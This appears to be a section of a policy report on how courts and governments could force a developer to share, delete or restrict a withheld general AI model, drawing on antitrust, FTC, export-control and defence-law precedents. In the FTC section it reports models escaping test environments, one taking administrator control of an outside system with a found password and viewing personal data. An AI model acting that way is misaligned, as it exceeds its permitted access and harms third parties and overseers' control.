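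The economist Robin Mamrak estimates that competitors filed about 160 more American patent applications a year as a result of the compulsory licensing of Xerox's patents, an increase of around 1.4% in copier-related fields. All of the increase came from established Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh, which used the technology to make small, cheap copiers for customers Xerox had neglected. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) says the outcome differed from Bell's because patents were the main barrier to entry in copiers. The increase is small, but patent counts don't measure the lower prices that American customers also got.

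The other well-studied case comes from the First World War, when the US government took over German-owned patents and let American companies license them. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared nearly 130,000 chemical inventions across fields that the licences affected to different degrees, and found that the policy increased American invention by 20%.

The evidence from these cases is mostly reassuring about the common objection that owners will do less research if they expect to lose control of the results. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28% in the fields where Americans had received licences. Bell and Xerox cut their research in the affected fields only modestly. However, Bell was a regulated monopoly with fairly secure profits, and the German companies lost their rights in only one foreign country, during a war. A developer that expected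 to share every future general model might cut its spending much more.

### Why a licence of secrets is harder

A patent licence is mostly a promise not to sue. The patent describes the invention, so a licensee can start work without the owner's help. To license a trade secret, the owner has to write it down or deliver the files, and usually has to answer questions. The recipient can't easily tell whether something is missing. If the order turns out to be a mistake, a court can cancel a patent licence, but the recipients of a trade secret will still know it.

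A patent seldom contains everything a manufacturer needs. American companies got the German dye patents after the First World War but struggled to make the dyes, and in 1920 du Pont hired several chemists away from Bayer. Bell, by contrast, taught other companies how to make its transistor. In 1952, while the government's lawsuit against it was still pending, it charged companies $25,000 each towards a licence and taught their engineers for nine days. The manual that followed became known as "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

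International law also treats patents and trade secrets differently. Under Article 31 of the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, the main treaty on intellectual property, a government can let others use a patented invention without the owner's consent if they first try to negotiate and the owner gets adequate payment. The government can waive the negotiation in an emergency, or after a court or agency finds anticompetitive conduct. Article 39 requires countries to protect secrets against dishonest commercial practices. It sets no rules for compulsory licences but doesn't forbid them, whereas Article 21 expressly forbids them for trademarks. A government could therefore argue that TRIPS leaves it free to order disclosure, though the owner's country would probably object.

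The EU's regulation on compulsory licensing in a crisis, which it adopted in late 2025, won't fill the gap. It covers patents and closely related rights, and it doesn't oblige owners to disclose trade secrets. A developer that has patented little and keeps its general model on its own computers has little to fear from it. To reach the model, a government would need another basis, such as competition law or a condition on doing business. (It may also have wartime and security powers.)

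### Microsoft's secret protocols

The European Commission's case against Microsoft is the best-known example of a company having to reveal secrets to competitors. In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems. Microsoft had withheld details of its protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages, so competitors' servers for sharing files, running printers and checking passwords couldn't work fully with Windows. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to supply complete and accurate specifications.

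Microsoft had to tell competitors what messages to send and how to interpret the replies, so that they could write their own programs, but it did not have to hand over its source code. Microsoft objected that the protocols were valuable secrets containing important innovations. The EU's General Court rejected this objection in 2007, finding no reason to protect secret technology more strongly than technology disclosed in a patent application. A developer therefore couldn't defeat a European order just by pointing out that its general model is a trade secret.

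Competitors waited 43 months for a usable licence at a reasonable price. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million because the specifications were still incomplete and inaccurate. The next dispute was over the price of the secret information. Microsoft at first wanted 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue, but by October 2007 it was charging a flat €10,000. The Commission fined it €899 million for the earlier prices, and the General Court later cut that fine to €860 million. Microsoft's fines totalled about €1.64 billion.

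The 2002 judgment in the American case also required Microsoft to license protocols. This requirement was due to expire in 2007, but problems with the documentation extended it to May 2011. A committee of outside experts tested the documents and reported the errors it found to Microsoft. The judgment had two protections that an AI developer would want to copy. Microsoft could withhold details whose disclosure would compromise the security of systems such as encryption and antivirus software, and it could require licensees to show a real business need.

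A protocol is much easier to document than a way of training AI. Engineers can test a protocol specification by building a server and seeing whether Windows responds correctly. Fully testing a documented training method would require another company to try to train an equally good model with it, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the attempt fails, the developer can blame the recipient's engineers, chips or data, and a court would have trouble deciding who was right.

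### Google's search data

A more recent order covers both secret data and a running service. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the following year he decided on remedies. According to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, the six-year final judgment requires Google to share its web index, features such as query corrections, and data on how people use its search engine with "qualified competitors". Google must also syndicate its search results, which means these competitors can show them to their own users. Mehta refused to force Google to sell its Chrome browser and left its advertising data out of the sharing.

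Google asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data sharing while it appealed, arguing that it would have to "irreversibly disclose" valuable assets and user data, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Mehta refused on 7 May 2026 because, with the sharing still months away, nobody had concrete evidence of harm. He left Google free to ask again, and MLex (2026) reported that the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, to give Google time to do that.

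Google and the government have both appealed. The government wants the appeal court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October 2026 they asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. Meanwhile, they have been arguing over how often Google must supply data, how many searches it must answer for competitors and how to certify those competitors. Google complains that the government's proposals go beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

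The government filed this lawsuit in October 2020, so more than five and a half years passed without any sharing. A search index is still valuable after that long because Google keeps updating it, whereas a general model from 2020 would be worth almost nothing today.

Google's objection that disclosure is irreversible would be even stronger for a general model. If an appeal court overturned the order after a competitor had received the weights, the competitor could return the file but would keep everything it had learned or distilled from the model. A judge who ordered a developer to hand over weights would therefore have good reason to delay the transfer until the appeal was decided. Syndication is easier to stop, since Google can cut off the results.

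### Paying for pesticide data

American pesticide law lets competitors benefit from a company's secret tests without seeing them. A manufacturer has to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data before it can sell a pesticide. When a competitor applies to sell a similar product, the EPA can rely on the first company's data if the competitor offers to pay for it. If the two companies can't agree on the amount, an arbitrator sets it. For data on new ingredients, the first company gets ten years of exclusive use before the EPA can rely on the data for a competitor's application.

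Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its tests, argued that the government was taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government must pay for them if it takes them. But whether there had been a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or revealing data submitted then could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the EPA might use its data to help competitors and chose to apply anyway, so that use was not a taking.

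Congress could use a similar bargain for AI. From a set date, it could require developers who sell products made with a general model to share specified information about that model. A law that suddenly demanded the weights of existing models would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, and compensation could run to many billions of dollars. Courts also limit what a government can demand in return for permission to sell. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

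The pesticide system would work better for safety test results than for models. If one developer has shown at great expense that a safeguard works, a regulator could let others rely on the result for a fee. Competitors would save money without getting anything that helped them build a general model.

### Four orders for a general model

A court could order the owner of a withheld general model to hand over the weights, give hosted access, permit distillation or teach its methods. The effects on competitors and public safety would vary greatly from one order to another.

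| Order | Help to competitors | Misuse risk | Supervision | How quickly the benefit dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | Large and immediate for companies with enough chips | Highest, and irreversible if a copy leaks | Hard once others hold copies | Within months, unless the order covers new models |
| Give hosted access | Enough to build products, but competitors stay dependent | Moderate, since filters and vetting still work | Easiest, because the developer can log every request | Slowly, if competitors get each new model |
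| Permit distillation | Moderate, and uncertain for a general model | High if the copy lacks safeguards | Hard after training | Within months, though competitors can repeat it |
| Teach the methods | Slow but lasting, for companies that can afford frontier training | Low at first, then higher as more companies build strong models | Hard to check that the teaching is complete | Slowly for basic methods, faster for exact settings |

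An order to hand over the model's weights would free competitors from the developer most quickly. They could run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and make narrow products from it. But they could also remove its safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights from any recipient. A court could limit the order to recipients with security as good as the developer's, but that would exclude most start-ups, the group that gained most from Bell's patents. Officials would also have to inspect each recipient, because the developer could no longer see how people used the model. A court could instead order the developer to give a copy only to a government testing body, which would greatly improve supervision but wouldn't restore competition.

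A decree or licence could require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and serves competitors through an API, much as Google must supply search results. The developer could still refuse requests about weapons, investigate suspicious customers and shut down accounts. Outsiders would also learn what the model can do. Hosted access would effectively end the withholding arrangement, because the developer would again be selling a gated general model, even if only to approved companies.

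The court would have to keep monitoring the terms. A developer that didn't want to serve competitors could charge too much, answer slowly, impose low usage limits or reserve its best version for its own products. It could blame any of these on a shortage of chips, sometimes truthfully. It would also see its competitors' requests, which might reveal what they were building. An order would therefore need rules on price, speed and confidentiality, and probably a technical committee like the one in the Microsoft case. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that forced sharing would "discourage competitors from building their own products". This concern is fair for hosted access, because a competitor with cheap access to a frontier model has less reason to train one.

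An order allowing distillation would stop the developer from enforcing its ban on training competing models, at least against approved companies. It would also have to forbid the developer from blocking those companies or secretly altering the answers they receive. Permission to distil a narrow product would give competitors little beyond that product's skill, so the order would have to include hosted access to the general model.

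The court could go further and require the developer to reveal the model's reasoning or its token probabilities. Competitors that trained on this material would have their own models, which they could keep using if the developer cut them off. However, those models might have many of the original's dangerous abilities without its filters. Limiting the permission to train to harmless subjects wouldn't fully solve this, since general reasoning learned from one subject can help with another.

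The FTC has ordered a company to provide training before. In *In the Matter of Xidex Corporation* (1983), it required a microfilm company to sell technology acquired from other firms and to give the buyer customer lists, a free licence for another of Xidex's technologies and 12 months of training. The order addressed the buyer's lack of a market as well as its lack of knowledge, which the Bell decree had failed to do.

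Teaching competitors the company's methods would take longest to help them, because they would have to collect data, rent chips and train their own model. But a good method can improve every later model, so the benefit would outlast that of a single set of weights. Nobody could misuse the model immediately, but more companies would eventually be able to build models like it, and regulators would have more laboratories to watch. Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs, so a court couldn't realistically limit the methods to the companies it approved.

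All four orders could arrive too late. If a developer replaced its general model every six months, and competitors waited as long as they did for Microsoft's protocols, the number of newer generations by then would be:

43 ÷ 6 ≈ 7

The court could require access to whichever model the developer uses at the time, rather than to a named model. It would need to define "uses" carefully. If the order covered only models that run inside the developer's products, the developer could move its best model to research and supply competitors with the second best. If it covered research models too, competitors would get unfinished systems that nobody had fully tested for dangers.

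The price would also be difficult to set. AT&T licensed its existing patents free because it agreed to in a settlement. In a 1947 case about titanium pigments, with du Pont among the defendants, the U.S. Supreme Court approved compulsory patent licences but declined to make them royalty-free. A developer that lost in court could therefore expect some payment. For hosted access, a judge could start from the published prices of similar models. Nobody sells the weights of a withheld frontier model, so they have no market price, and the developer would say they were worth more than any competitor could pay.

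A careful court would most likely order hosted access, which resembles services that developers already sell, keeps the safeguards in place and can end if an appeal succeeds. The main weakness is that the developer would still control its competitors' access to the model. A court that doubted the developer's good faith might also give competitors the right to distil the model on harmless subjects, so that they could gradually become independent.

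### Orders to delete a model

An order can also require a company to delete a model rather than share it. In several settlements since 2021, the FTC has made companies delete models built with data they had improperly obtained or used. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without properly telling them. It had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with their biometric information. In 2022, the diet company WW had to delete algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete models derived from the face images it had used to look for suspected shoplifters.

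Such an order could be ruinous for a company that makes all its products from one general model. Whether the products would survive depends on how they use that model:

- An application that runs the general model, such as a code scanner, would stop working until the company replaced the model.
- A narrow model that the company had tuned or pruned from the general model contains some of its weights. It would almost certainly fall under an order worded like Everalbum's.
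- A narrow model distilled into a fresh network is harder to classify. It never saw the disputed data, but it learned from answers that the data helped to produce. An order covering everything "derived" from the data would probably include it, while one covering models trained "using" the data might not.
- A model that the general model merely helped to engineer, such as Mythos 5's cell-matching model, should normally be safe because it learned from separate measurements.
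- Finished results, such as a proof or a drug molecule, aren't models at all, so an order would have to mention them specifically.

The FTC orders deletion to stop companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have used, which would favour reading a deletion order broadly. Otherwise, a company could distil the general model into a narrow one just before deleting it and keep profiting from the data. Having trained the narrow model from random weights would therefore be a weak defence.

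The models in these settlements were small and had fairly specific uses, but a general model learns from trillions of words, and the disputed data might be a tiny fraction. A developer would argue that deleting the whole model was out of proportion to the offence, and might offer to make it unlearn the data. Experiments on unlearning suggest that a regulator should be sceptical, because a model can pass a test and still retain what it was meant to forget. The reliable remedy is to train again without the data, which could cost a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars and take several months.

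Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose model deletion on a company that contested it. Private plaintiffs have sometimes accepted less, as when Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books and agreed to destroy the downloaded files but didn't have to delete its models.

A developer can reduce the danger by recording which data trained each model and which model trained each product. It could then show that some products have no connection with the disputed data. It could also store a narrow model's independent training data separately, so that it could rebuild the product with a different teacher model.

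### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible harm to consumers since the summer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported the inquiry on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

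Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each FTC demand runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the companies. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

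The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, for example by exaggerating how well a company contains its models. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test matters more for a withheld model, because a company makes fewer promises to the public about a model it doesn't sell.

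Anthropic's disclosures include an incident that might support a case. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes how four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, because a mistake during work with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed the personal data of one person, who had no way to avoid it. But harm to one person is a weak basis for a case, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. It has since suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments.

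If the FTC found a violation, the most likely result would be a settlement requiring better security and honest claims about safety. FTC orders of this kind usually last 20 years, and many require an outside assessor to review the company every two years. An order that covered internal models as well as products would let regulators see much more of a withheld general model than they can now. It could also limit how the company tests dangerous abilities or lets its models use the internet. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each breach of an order.

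The FTC is less likely to require deletion. It has done so where a company built its model with data it had no right to use, and a model that breaks out of a test doesn't fit that pattern. However, Almazora reports that the demand sent to Anthropic also covers privacy and data protection. If the FTC found that a company had broken its own promises by training its general model on customers' conversations, the earlier settlements would be directly relevant, and the company's narrow products could be at risk too.

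It would be surprising if the FTC ordered a developer to give competitors access. The agency also enforces competition law, but in this inquiry it has described possible harm to consumers, and widening access to a model that escaped during testing would be an odd way to protect them. It is more likely to push the developer to keep such a model internal for longer.

A 20-year order may be cancelled early. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service, saying that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

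## Responding to government orders to supply or restrict the model

Competition cases usually take years, but a government that invokes national security can act within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two best models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The US government has powers to obtain a model for its own use, decide who else may have it, and keep the model or its results secret. Some of these powers have little effect on a general model that its developer has never sold, while others could stop the developer's own staff from using it.

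### Obtaining the model for the state

A government's easiest way to get a model is to buy it. In June 2026 President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a developer can refuse to sell, or attach conditions. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon originally accepted those terms, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). In January, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

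On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to get its software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic defended its limits, and the administration went ahead with the supply-chain label. The two sides were still fighting over the label in federal court in August, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Rozenshtein points out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger and the other treated it as essential to the country.

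The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during that war. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

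The government's power to have its orders filled first is little use for getting a general model that nobody can buy. If the developer sold a code scanner, the government could demand priority, but it would get only the scanner. To get the general model, it would have to make the company supply something it has never offered to anyone. Some agencies believe the Act allows this, but Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", though Commerce can override that rule.

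The government would argue that the model already exists and that the developer's staff use it every day, so officials would just be new users of the same product. It could make a similar argument about safeguards. One question in February was whether Claude without its contractual limits was the same product or a new one. Rozenshtein considers the point contestable but thinks the Act's broad wording may favour the government. He thinks an order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A company that withholds its general model may already have weakened its own objection to such an order, because its employees often use a version that complies with any request, and the government could ask for that version without requiring any retraining.

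A demand for the weights would have a weaker legal basis than a demand for hosted access. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted the weights would probably have to get a new law passed or persuade a court that an order to supply a "service" includes handing over the weights.

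The Act's main powers will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. A temporary spending law signed in September extended them only until then (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Any lapse may be short, since Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the most recent lapse, in autumn 2025, was over by the end of November. A pending bill would extend the powers by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

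Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government and its contractors can also use a patented invention without permission, and the patent owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. In the early 1960s the military relied on this law to buy cheap tetracycline, an antibiotic, from an Italian supplier despite Pfizer's American patent. The law would do little to help the government obtain a withheld model, because it doesn't make the owner deliver anything and a developer that relies on secrecy has few patents to use. It also doesn't cover trade secrets, so the government would need another legal power to take them and would owe compensation under the Constitution.

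No court has settled the main questions about a forced supply of AI:

- whether the Defense Production Act can make a company supply a product that it has never sold;
- whether removing a contract's limits on use creates a new product;
- whether forcing a company to retrain its model would violate its freedom of speech.

Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that model weights may not count as speech. This uncertainty can help the government, because a threat works if the company will not risk losing in court. Other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work when Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

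### Deciding who else may have the model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. It also cites no specific statute that would support one, and courts would quickly block a permit system without such support, according to the legal site Just Security.

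The Commerce Department could use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce told it to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

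The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Outsiders still can't judge who was right about the risk, but Anthropic had to obey before the dispute was resolved.

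After two weeks of talks, Commerce let a few American organisations use Mythos 5 again. DW calls them cybersecurity firms, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls them government organisations. Commerce lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards and promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports. Fable returned to the market on 1 July.

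Of these powers, export control can restrict a company's internal work the most. A developer can withhold a model from every customer and still make a deemed export by letting a foreign researcher work with it. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so an order like the one in June could halt much of the internal work that makes withholding worthwhile. AI Futures Notes suggests that the June order may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable, though not its development of new models.

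A company that challenged such an order could argue that offering hosted access to its model isn't an export, since users never receive the weights. Commerce had advised in earlier guidance that a provider doesn't export software merely by letting foreigners use it over the internet. The government could reply that the model's answers themselves contain sensitive technology, such as instructions for exploiting a flaw. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, which left that question open.

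OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, more cautiously. On 26 June it gave the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their restricted cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

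The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside testers of Fable's safeguards. The administration was still refusing to release details in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

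Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces give one person's view. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). They have a good case, because although a developer can still legally release a model without asking, it now knows that Commerce might order it to withdraw the model three days later. For a company with billions of dollars in monthly revenue, that threat may be as effective as a licence requirement.

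A developer that never plans to release its general model has no upcoming launch for officials to review. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", so it could still volunteer the model, but it has less reason to. Its narrow products are harder to classify. A code scanner that runs the general model gives customers some use of it, and outsiders can't tell whether that counts as a release without seeing the framework. A separate narrow model would be assessed separately. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a very narrow tool for finding and exploiting software flaws might qualify, while a model that designs biological viruses might not.

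### Keeping inventions and findings secret

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any patent application that might harm national security if it became public. If an agency decides that it would, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who breaks it can lose any right to the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes them. In the early 2020s about 6,000 orders were in force.

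The government has used the Act against cryptography. In 1978 it issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, after he applied to patent an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

This Act poses little risk to a company that files no patent applications, and a company that withholds its general model wants to keep its methods secret anyway. The risk is greater if the company sells the model's discoveries. For example, if the model designed a new radar component, the company might apply for a patent before selling the design, and a secrecy order could then prevent the sale.

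The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, whether or not a patent is involved. The government interprets this to include private work, so a developer whose internal model produced such a design could have secrecy duties even if nobody outside the company has used the model. Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography or for AI in general.

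Officials have instead asked companies to cooperate. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

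The Times described a request, and no statute clearly lets the NSA stop a private company's research of this kind. A ban on publishing the findings would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they decided it, so the law on publishing dangerous findings from an AI model is still unclear.

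Still, the request covered research inside the companies as well as what they sell, so it went further than a patent secrecy order usually can. It also suggests a problem for a company that hopes to earn its income from finished results, because the state may most want to suppress the findings that buyers would pay most for. Secrecy can also weaken security. If a weakness is kept secret and somebody else finds it, the people who could have fixed it will have lost time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

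### Whether these powers help a company to withhold

For now, government orders mostly make withholding more attractive, because releasing a powerful general model can lead to a review, a delay or an order to withdraw it. Anthropic lost 18 days of Fable sales in June, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview and permission for a broad launch. Those delays were short, but they came early, when a new model has the fewest competitors. A company selling narrow models with little hacking ability would be less likely to face such delays.

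A developer can cite government pressure to customers who complain that it has cut them off. That explanation carries less weight in an American court, at least if several developers have acted together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't escape liability for fixing prices by showing that officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. A developer that restricts its model because of a phone call from officials should therefore ask for the instruction and its legal basis in writing.

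The longer a company withholds a model, the more reason the state has to take an interest in it. In February the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI when Anthropic wouldn't accept its terms. If one company had a general model far better than anything on sale, the Pentagon would have no alternative supplier, and its claim that national defence required access would be much more convincing. Officials would first have to know about the model, but a developer that publishes impressive discoveries or wants to sell to the government can't keep the model's abilities secret for long.

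Officials seem unlikely to seize the model outright when they can get most of what they want by negotiating. The company would probably keep the weights, give security agencies hosted access, let officials help decide who else may use the model, and sell narrow products to the public. This arrangement could last for years, but the company would give up some control over the general model. The terms would also depend on good relations with whoever was in office. Anthropic had worked with the government on access to Mythos before June, but that didn't protect it from the export order.

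Before an order arrives, a developer that wants to keep more control should know which employees and customers have access to each model and be able to cut off one group without shutting down the rest. It should also decide what hosted access it would offer the government, and which uses it would refuse, while it still has time to negotiate. A company with a few hundred vetted customers could check their nationalities in a day or two, which Anthropic could hardly have done for everyone using Fable.
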